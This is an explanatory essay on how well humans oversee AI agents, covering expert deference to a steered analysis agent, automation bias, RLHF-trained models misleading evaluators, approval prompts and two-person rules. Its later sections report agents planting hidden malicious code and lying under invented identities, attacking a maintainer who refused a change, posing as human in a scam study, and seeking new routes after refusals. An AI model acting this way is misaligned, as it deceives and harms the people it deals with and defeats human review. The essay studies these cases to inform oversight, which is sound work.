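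A coin flip decided which measure each analyst's agent would favour. The agent was told to raise the choice of measure when the analysis reached that point and to make the strongest case the data allowed. It was not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against it. The other three analytical decisions worked the same way. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and 新智元 gives the agreement rates.

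| Decision | The two options | Followed the agent's lean |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight given to each farm | Equal, or in proportion to production | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time, or compare levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Farms covered | Those enrolled in the service, or all members | 81% |

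On average, analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, as mentioned earlier, but some would have chosen it anyway. To account for this, the researchers compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83. Roughly speaking, the agent determined 72% of the choices, and the analysts would have made the other 28% the same way whatever it said. Half of that 28% matched the agent's favoured option by chance, which brings the total to 86%.

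### Most of them had no view to defend

The agent rarely had to change an analyst's mind. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Analysts who already had a view did only somewhat better. 新智元 reports that in 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. When the agent then disagreed, the analyst switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent wrote the code, then argued against two of the plan's main choices, and the analyst told the agent to follow its own recommendation.

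We can't tell from this whether the agent changed the analyst's mind or the analyst didn't think the point was worth arguing about. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along". The remedy depends on which happened, because someone who was persuaded needs to hear the other side of the argument, while someone who went along needs a reason to care which option they choose.

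### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards, the researchers asked the analysts to explain why they had picked each option, without looking back at the conversation. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent, and just over half saw the recommendation as more their own. Those who had followed the agent on all four decisions were about as confident in their recommendation as those who had departed from it at least once (71 against 73 out of 100).

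The 15% figure is less damning than it sounds. The analysts were explaining why one option was better, and someone convinced by a good argument would naturally give the argument without saying where it came from. Leaving out the agent did not mean denying its influence. Still, readers of the explanations could not tell that a coin flip had decided most of the choices.

Experts outside AI research have given stronger denials. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers showed property listings with manipulated asking prices to estate agents and students. The estate agents' valuations followed the false prices as closely as the students' did. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the estate agents mostly denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgement.

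### Influence without a lie

The coding agent influenced the analysts by "making the case for only one option", in words Cornelißen quotes from the researchers, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. It didn't need to deceive anyone about the data, and the analysts could check every claim it made and find nothing wrong. None of them suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views.

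As Cornelißen points out, a review that looks only for errors will miss this kind of influence. Turner suggests that it's better to have the agent explain why a competent analyst might choose differently, and to work out how the conclusion would change under the alternatives. The second is practical here because four decisions with two options each give only 16 combinations, and a coding agent could run all of them. If the service passed the board's test in seven and failed in nine, the board would know that the data didn't settle whether the service passed.

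The problem can arise even when nobody plants a lean. Cornelißen reports that when the researchers ran the agent with no assigned lean, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The coin flips sent different analysts in different directions, but in ordinary use everyone with the same agent would tend to get the same push. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) relays the researchers' warning that this could create a false consensus. Ten teams might reach the same conclusion and appear to confirm it independently, when all of them had taken the same advice about how to measure the result.

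### How far to trust the trial

The agent had much less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it leaned towards expanding the service, 54% of the analysts recommended doing so, against 36% when it leaned the other way. The researchers' main estimate of the effect was 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). By that stage the analysts had a productivity estimate and a target to compare it with, so less was open to dispute.

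The agent may still have influenced the recommendation through the four earlier decisions. Its randomly assigned leans on those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or drop the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This was an exploratory analysis of a small sample, so the exact figure may not replicate. But such influence is plausible, because each of the four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points.

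A bigger limitation is that there were no wrong answers. An analyst who doesn't mind which of two sound methods to use loses little by accepting a colleague's suggestion, and may save time for more important work. The same analysts might have objected if the agent had proposed something indefensible. The client was also fictional, the data were synthetic, and the participants knew the methods but not the field. An agricultural economist would probably have had firmer views about hectares and costs. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, although flexible analysis could not explain an effect as large as 72 points.

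The trial had no group of novices, so it can't directly show whether experts resist better. IT之家 reports that, within the sample, neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably predicted who would be less influenced. The trial had only 50 people, all fairly expert, so it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from experience.

Letting the agent help may also improve the analysts' work. Blind reviewers found serious errors in 3 of the 50 analyses done with AI and in 6 of the 11 done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. But those 11 analysts had chosen to work alone, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. If AI caused even part of the gap, banning the agent would make the analysts more independent but their work worse.

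### When the AI is wrong

Most research on experts and AI concerns advice that is plainly right or wrong. With such advice, automation bias produces two kinds of error: people act on a wrong recommendation, or they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Both can happen without anyone intending them, but a manipulator can exploit the same bias, since people who rarely check advice when it is good are unlikely to start when it is bad.

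Experience reduces these errors but doesn't come close to eliminating them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the rating was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right answer about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right on only 20% of scans and the moderately experienced on 25%. The very experienced were right on 46%, so a wrong rating still cut their accuracy almost by half.

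The Transmitter describes an older study in which 50 professional mammogram readers worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled missed significantly more of the difficult cancers when they used the software. Six people are too few to support a strong conclusion, but skilled readers stand to lose the most accuracy if they start to rely on a tool that is worse than they are.

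*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) gives a more encouraging picture of how experts behave with AI agents. Twenty professionals with varying experience of data science thought aloud while using the same agent on a company's hiring assessment. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and examined the agent's work, but this meant they finished less. The study is tiny, but this is how one would want a reviewer to behave.

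Anthropic's data on how people use Claude Code also suggest that expertise in the subject of the work helps, since domain experts succeed more often and recover more easily from errors and misunderstandings. The same research describes people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how. That seems sensible for software, but in the farming trial, decisions about how to do the work largely determined the answer.

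Expertise therefore seems to help most when there is a mistake to find. An experienced analyst can recognise an invalid method, and an experienced radiologist may see a tumour that the software has labelled harmless. Neither skill helps an expert notice that an adviser has recommended one valid method over another because of a coin flip. Experts can miss even harmful steering, as the physicians did in the study by Barrit and colleagues.

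### Does training, accountability or more time help?

General training in AI doesn't seem to be enough. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, 44 physicians diagnosed written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate an AI's output critically. Half of them got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. This group scored 73%, against 85% for the group whose recommendations had no deliberate errors.

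Some forms of accountability help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students running a simulated flight task made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Having to answer for other things, such as response time, didn't help. In an earlier simulator study by the same group, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference, but pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. These studies are old and involved much simpler machines, but they suggest that telling reviewers they are responsible won't help much if their company judges them by how many cases they clear.

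Rosbach and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Wrong advice overturned 7% of initially correct estimates. Time pressure didn't increase this rate, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The rate may be low partly because the experts recorded their own estimates first.

More time helps only if people spend it checking. Iqbal's experts gave up part of the task to check, which an employer with a deadline might count as poor performance. The analyst who spent 40 minutes preparing a plan still let the agent make two of the plan's main choices.

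### When training rewards the AI for convincing its evaluators

Expert reviewers face a further difficulty if developers train an AI on human approval, because the training can teach it to look right as well as to be right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) gave an early demonstration. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers applied it to two models that are small by today's standards, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs.

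People then had between three and ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. They approved more of the models' answers after the training, but the models hadn't become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs. Although nobody had asked either model to mislead people, the first had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. The second wrote programs that were harder to read and that failed in ways evaluators' simple tests didn't catch.

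Later work found that this kind of training can produce manipulation aimed at particular people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. An expert who tested such a model and saw only good behaviour would have no reason to object.

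The problem also reached a product with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from its other evaluations and a trial with users, and released the update.

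One proposed remedy is to ask for feedback later. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues (2025) had evaluators judge a chatbot's advice after seeing its simulated consequences, such as whether a recommended product did what the buyer needed. Models trained this way helped people reach their goals more often than models trained on immediate approval. This works for advice with a visible outcome, but it would help the farming analysts less, because they could wait years and still not learn whether hectares had been the better measure.

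### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, education and parts of policing. The system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
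- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop it safely

A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 also requires a second person to confirm some biometric identifications.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

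The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. Qazi's physicians had trained in evaluating AI output, and the warnings in the previous section mostly changed what people thought of an AI without reducing its influence. The power to override an AI is also a weak safeguard, since all 50 farming analysts could have overruled their agent at any time and most saw no reason to. Article 14 itself doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers catch a bad recommendation. It might not have covered the farming analysis at all, since advising a cooperative on its services isn't an obvious high-risk use.

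### Can an oversight requirement make things worse?

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that requiring human oversight of algorithms can give false reassurance. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. The evidence suggests that people can't do what these policies expect of them, because they defer to bad recommendations and often override good ones. In Green's view, the requirement still lets an agency justify adopting a flawed system on the grounds that a person makes the final decision, and then blame that person when something goes wrong.

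Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review that case and reject it. The farming cooperative would have to test whether analysts can resist the agent before treating their signatures as a safeguard.

Some evidence suggests that Green's first step is too pessimistic. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied US child-welfare workers who decided which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused their software to display some incorrect risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations needed a supervisor's approval. They had other information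 about each family, so they could notice when a score didn't fit. The farming analysts had no comparable information to show that the agent's preference was arbitrary.

Another reply is that people in these systems do more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list other roles, including giving reasons for a decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects and taking over when a system fails. A job applicant may reasonably want a human to hear an appeal even if humans are no more accurate than the software. But this supports Green on the narrower point, because appointing someone to hear appeals doesn't make them good at spotting manipulation. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say which role they intend and to give the person the means to perform it.

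The legal scholar Johann Laux accepts that overseers may be unreliable and proposes designing institutions to allow for this, including checks on the overseers. Defenders of the AI Act can add that, besides Article 14, it has rules on accuracy, data quality and risk management, so a flawed system shouldn't pass just because a person is watching it. This partly answers Green, although the Act lets providers of most listed high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

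Green's second step is harder to answer, because an untested overseer can reassure people as much as a good one. Organisations could test their overseers by copying the farming trial. They would randomly assign an agent's preference on some low-stakes decisions, tell staff that such tests happen, and measure how often the outcome changes with the assigned preference.

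## What do people do when an AI agent asks them for something?

People approve nearly every permission request they get from a coding agent. Most of those requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show poor judgement. But when Anthropic planted a plainly dangerous command among the harmless ones, 86% of testers approved that too. People are less likely to agree when an agent asks them to accept work into a project they are responsible for.

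An AI agent that makes a request may need only a click, often on a matter the person has no opinion about, whereas an AI adviser has to affect what the person thinks.

### How an approval prompt works

A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a failing test. Before the agent takes a step, such as running a command, the software around it checks whether a standing rule allows that step. If no rule does, the agent pauses and a prompt lets the developer allow the step once, allow all similar steps from then on, or refuse. Claude Code originally asked by default before running commands or modifying files, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

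The prompt shows the command and often a short description of its purpose, both usually written by the AI. The command is the text that will run, but the description is only the agent's account of it. An agent that has misunderstood the task will repeat its mistake in the description, and one with a hidden objective can describe the step in whatever way suits that objective. A stranger may even be behind the request. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that instructions hidden in a web page or file can steer an agent that reads them. The wording can also push people towards approval. To avoid this, the prompts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) described each action without recommending approval.

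The approval prompt doesn't show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is inside the script.

An approval prompt also doesn't show the combined effect of several steps. A user might ask for a customer report and forbid the agent to publish it. Copying the report to a shared folder is harmless, and making a shared folder public is sometimes fine, but together the two steps publish the report. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a review screen that shows what the user wanted and what the steps would do together. People who used it understood more and decided faster than people who had the same evidence in a log. They also approved fewer unsafe actions, though the sample was too small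 to be confident about that difference.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that agents look for another route when someone turns down a request, so a developer who refuses a command may soon face a different one with the same effect.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It is hard to tell from this rate whether they review the prompts carefully. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of all requests and someone who never read the prompts would approve 100%, and both figures are higher than the actual rate.

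By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That is plausible, since a plan is in plain language and concerns what the user wants. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, whereas few developers care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Turning off prompts can do more damage than approving them hastily. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files partly to problems with user review. In 80 of those reports, the user had turned on automatic approval,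 and 31 involved a prompt that didn't tell the user enough (some reports fall under both).

*Let the Agent Do It?* argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some of those actions may not have needed close review. But reading every line of the finished code won't reveal that the agent deleted a file or read a password along the way.

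Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Perhaps the heaviest users hear about more incidents and also face more approval prompts.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Researchers can test whether people review an AI agent's requests carefully by planting one that they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

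Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Part of the decline may have occurred because testers who clicked through quickly would have reached 50 prompts more often. Fatigue can't be the main problem, because even early in a session testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

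The company gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions without asking the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%) and let 116 through. The testers had caught 6 of those 116.

Anthropic compared people with a product that it wanted to make the default, and the testers had little reason to care about a test environment. Developers might check more carefully if their own database were at risk. The published results also leave out how often the testers and auto mode refused safe commands. But the gap between the hit rates of 14% and 89% is large enough that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

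In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice makes sense if people examine a rare and serious request more carefully than one prompt among dozens, but the experiment didn't test whether they do.

### Asking people to accept work

Agents also ask people to accept finished work. On GitHub, where programmers share code, anyone can propose a change to a public project, and the project's maintainers decide whether to accept it. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' proposals by 400 people who had each done at least ten. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Most of the reviews that didn't approve a proposal contained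 comments without a verdict.

That is far below 97%, but it rose with experience, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this better than well-founded trust does, because reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But the drop in comments is weak evidence for this, because better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments.

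The researchers had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study, so approval may have risen because the agents improved. But approval followed each reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date, which one wouldn't expect if improvement were the only cause. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects also fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

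An agent can also use accepted work to support its next request. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026) describes an agent, Kai Gritun, which joined GitHub on 1 February 2026 and proposed 103 changes to 95 projects within two weeks. Maintainers accepted several of them, some in important projects. The agent also emailed maintainers to ask for paid work, citing the accepted changes as proof of competence. Each acceptance may have been reasonable on its merits, but it also helped build the reputation of an agent the maintainers knew nothing about.

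### The agent that tried to get malicious code accepted

The attempt on an open-source project, which AISI disclosed in August 2026, began with a routine test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most belonged to a single chain of events, so the count is a poor guide to how often agents behave like this.

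In that chain, an agent mistakenly decided that a public GitHub project was connected to its challenge. It proposed a change containing hidden malicious code, asked for the project's approval, and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI doesn't know how far the agent understood that these people were real. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge by the permitted route.

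The public warning came from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to (Reuters, 2026). Demir wrote on the project's page that the change contained malware. The agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for the code. Demir told Reuters that these replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Claude to help evaluate it. Both confirmed his suspicion, and the maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

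AISI credits a human reviewer with catching the code. In the Reuters account, the maintainer agreed with Demir only after the public argument, so it's unclear what would have happened without Demir. AISI describes the margin between failure and success in several cases as "narrow", because the outcome depended on people being vigilant rather than on a technical barrier.

Demir realised that he was being deceived, but not that an AI was doing it. He told Reuters that he had assumed he was dealing with a human "because it was clearly lying to me".

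### Retaliation against a maintainer who refused

An AI agent can publicly attack someone who refuses its request. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library matplotlib, closed a small code change proposed by an AI agent. The task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The agent published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. It then linked to the post from the closed request and accused him of prejudice, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). It later posted an apology.

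It is uncertain how much of this the agent did by itself. Willison noted that an owner could easily have told it what to write. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the owner later came forward anonymously and denied asking for the post or reading it before publication. The owner had given the agent a personality file with instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. Shambaugh believes the agent probably wrote the post on its own, but the owner let the agent run for six more days after the attack appeared.

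Shambaugh could see exactly what the agent was doing, but recognising this sort of pressure offers little protection, because the damage to a person's reputation depends on what other people believe. About a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent. A volunteer who expects a public attack after every refusal might still decide that rejecting a harmless-looking change isn't worth the trouble.

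### Requests after a week of friendly conversation

Some requests come only after days or weeks of building trust. In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend someone over several weeks, mostly by text, and then steer them into a fake investment. Criminals can also use synthetic voice or video to pose as a victim's colleague.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated the trust-building stage with 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community. The volunteers believed they were helping with research on how people form relationships online. For seven days, each volunteer chatted on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day with each of two partners, a human and an AI agent instructed to pass as human. Both partners followed agendas based on real scammers' playbooks, and on the last day both asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

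Ten participants (46%) installed the app the AI recommended, and four (18%) installed the one a human recommended. Participants also reported trusting the AI more (p = 0.007). The difference in installations is less certain. By the usual test for paired results, it would be statistically significant only if all four people who installed the human's app had also installed the AI's. The apps were also of different kinds, as the human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool.

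The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, so the experiment doesn't show that AI beats professional scammers. It also doesn't show that people would hand over their savings as readily as they install a free app. The AI may have done well simply because it was more available and attentive. Participants sent it 70–80% of their messages, and several described it as a good listener.

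Some participants had doubts during the week, but nearly all came to believe that their partner was human. One asked the AI whether it was using AI to write its answers, and accepted its claim that it was typing between work projects. Such questions don't help against a model instructed to lie. When Gressel and colleagues asked three models playing the role similar direct questions, none ever identified itself as an AI.

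After the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly said which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but the question was also easier, because choosing the likelier AI out of two partners takes much less suspicion than realising, unprompted, that a friend might not be a person.

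In the experiment, the AI made the closing request itself, whereas in real scam operations senior human staff still handled the final push for money. The researchers interviewed 34 insiders from late 2024 onwards, and none described a fully automated scam. All of them said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages.

### What helped people refuse

Matplotlib's rule let Shambaugh refuse without weighing the agent's arguments or even the quality of its code. The rule worked because the contributor was recognisably an AI, so it would not have stopped AISI's agent, which even Demir took for a person.

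Demir could inspect the code and run it, which gave him evidence that didn't depend on how convincing the replies were. Running it in isolation was also important. According to extracts that Willison published from AISI's technical report, the agent briefly had access to the environment in which a suspicious user tested the code. On an ordinary computer, testing the code could have given the agent access to the machine. Gressel's participants had no equivalent test, so those with doubts could only raise them with the partner they doubted.

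Claude's second opinion was useful but less dependable than a test. Mythos 5 is also a Claude model, and two models from one developer might share a blind spot. The chatbot Demir consulted did have one clear advantage over the agent, because it had no task that depended on his accepting the code.

Demir and the maintainer also had more time than someone working through approval prompts. AISI's timeline of the episode covers about a day and a half, long enough for a stranger to object, run a test and report the result. A developer who has to answer a prompt before the agent can continue is under pressure to decide at once, usually alone.

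Chance also played a large part. Demir came across the project because he wanted to improve his job prospects, and no procedure had sent him there. It's harder to say what protected the twelve people in the scam experiment who didn't install the AI's app, because some may not have wanted a productivity tool.

People are probably worse at refusing than the known cases suggest, because a harmful request that succeeds may never be discovered. AISI noticed its agent's activity through unusual network traffic, rather than a complaint from anyone the agent had approached. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

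## How much does a second person's approval add?

The two-person rule requires two people to approve a risky action, so that one can catch what the other misses. How much it helps depends on whether they make mistakes independently. If they do, and each catches 60% of manipulative requests, together they catch 84%. They usually do worse, because whatever fools one tends to fool the other. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where nurses have double-checked medicines for decades and researchers have found little benefit from the way they normally do it.

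### What one reviewer can catch

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organisation's AI agents make 10,000 requests for approval, 10 of them manipulative. A reviewer catches 60% of the manipulative requests and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. That catch rate would be good by the standards of the experiments on ordinary users. The reviewer stops six manipulative requests and approves four. They also flag about 500 of the 9,990 honest requests, so only about 1 flag in 85 is correct.

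Even a much better reviewer is vulnerable to an agent that can keep trying. If the reviewer catches 90% of manipulative requests and each attempt is independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten gets through (1 − 0.9^10). Real attempts aren't independent. A reviewer who has just refused one request may look harder at the next, which lowers the risk. But an agent can also change its story after each refusal, and Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on.

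### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose an action needs approval from two people, each of whom misses 40% of manipulative requests. If their misses are independent, 16% of those requests (40% of 40%) get past both people.

When their misses tend to coincide, the correlation *r* measures how strongly. It is 0 if one person's misses are unrelated to the other's, and 1 if they always miss the same requests. If each person misses a share *m* of manipulative requests, the share that both miss is:

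m² + r·m(1 − m)

The m² is the share of cases both reviewers would miss if they were independent. The rest is the covariance, the extra overlap due to correlation. It equals *r* times m(1 − m), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability *m*. With m = 0.4 and r = 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.16 + 0.12, or 28% of cases, so adding the second person brings half the benefit it would if they were independent.

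| Correlation between reviewers | Both miss, if each misses 40% | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Chance that one of ten attempts succeeds, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 22% | 3.3% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 5.5% | 43% |
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 65% |

Correlation between reviewers' errors increases the share of manipulative requests they miss proportionally more when the reviewers are good. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of manipulative requests will both miss 1 in 100 if their errors are independent, but more than 5 in 100 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

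A second reviewer also adds false alarms, since either person can now block an honest request. If each wrongly flags 5% of honest requests and their mistakes are independent, together they wrongly flag almost 10%. In the example with 10,000 requests, two reviewers hold up about 970 honest requests, compared with 500 for one reviewer, and only about 1 in 117 of their flags is correct.

### Why two people miss the same things

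Two reviewers who never communicate will still miss some of the same requests, because some requests are harder to judge than others. Suppose half of all manipulative requests are crude and half are subtle, and each reviewer misses 10% of the crude ones and 70% of the subtle ones. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, as before. But 1% of the crude requests and 49% of the subtle ones get past both reviewers, which averages 25% rather than 16%.

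In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, the human testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. Auto mode, the company's automated check, let 116 of the planted commands through. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught only 6. Adding the testers to auto mode would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

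Reviewers who rely on the same AI share a source of information as well as the difficulty of the request. The coding agent in the farming trial nearly always favoured the same options when nobody told it which to favour, so two analysts who consulted it would usually have heard the same case. If an AI writes one summary for two managers and leaves out an awkward fact, neither can object to that fact. People can also share working conditions. Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) describes a nurse who had to interrupt her own work to confirm a colleague's. She had the same shift and workload as her colleague and was looking at the same vial.

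The first person's approval can also influence the second's. A junior employee may not want to contradict a manager, and anyone may assume that a careful colleague has already found any problems. Sometimes the first person is less careful because someone else will check later. Psychologists call it social loafing when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. Social loafing makes each person miss more, so it does harm even if their misses don't overlap.

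The evidence on social loafing is mixed. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an experiment in which pairs monitoring a simulated chemical plant checked so much less that together they did no more checks than one person working alone. It describes another in which people proofreading a document spent less time on it and missed more errors when a highly reliable colleague had checked it first, but not when the colleague was less reliable.

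Cymek's own experiments were more encouraging. Participants searched 320 noisy images for a rare target letter. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, while pairs who couldn't see each other's marks found 70.9% between them. Members of these pairs happened to do a little better individually than people working alone. Two people with those hit rates, searching independently, would have found about 73%, so the partners' misses overlapped little more than chance would produce.

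In a second experiment, some participants saw marks supposedly left by a colleague. Cymek had scripted the marks to be correct for the first three-quarters of the images and to omit every target after that. Participants who saw the marks spent 7.0 seconds on each image, versus 8.9 for those who believed they were inspecting first. Yet they found 34% of the targets the colleague had missed, about the same as people working alone (36%). With around 20 people in each group, a moderate drop in detection could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that seeing someone else's verdict doesn't always ruin a second check.

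Nobody was trying to fool Cymek's participants, though. An AI that adapts its case to each reviewer could look for an argument that persuades both.

### A rule designed to stop rogue insiders

Banks have long used dual control, in which two employees must open a vault together, or one enters a large payment and another releases it. Neither can steal the money without an accomplice or a careless colleague. The US Air Force applies the same idea to nuclear weapons, so that no one person can launch a missile by accident or out of malice. When a Minuteman missile crew receives a launch order, both officers compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, which is kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. They then have to turn two keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both.

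These procedures ensure that two people take part, but not that either considers whether the action is wise. Both officers would accept a mistaken order if it had a valid code. Harold Hering, an Air Force major, asked how a launch officer could know that an order came from a sane president, and the Air Force discharged him in 1975.

AI companies use the rule to protect model weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run a model without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025) lists two-party authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 security controls. Anthropic's *Frontier model security* describes the general design, in which nobody has permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needs access must give a coworker a business reason, and the access is temporary.

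Requiring a second person's approval works well against a thief, who has to recruit an accomplice or lie convincingly to a colleague. It is weaker against an AI that manipulates an honest employee. Suppose an agent persuades an engineer that it needs access to the weights to fix an urgent fault. The engineer will repeat that argument in good faith to a coworker, who may have trusted the engineer for years. The rule still helps if the coworker asks something the engineer didn't think of. But a coworker who considers only whether the engineer is honest will approve the request.

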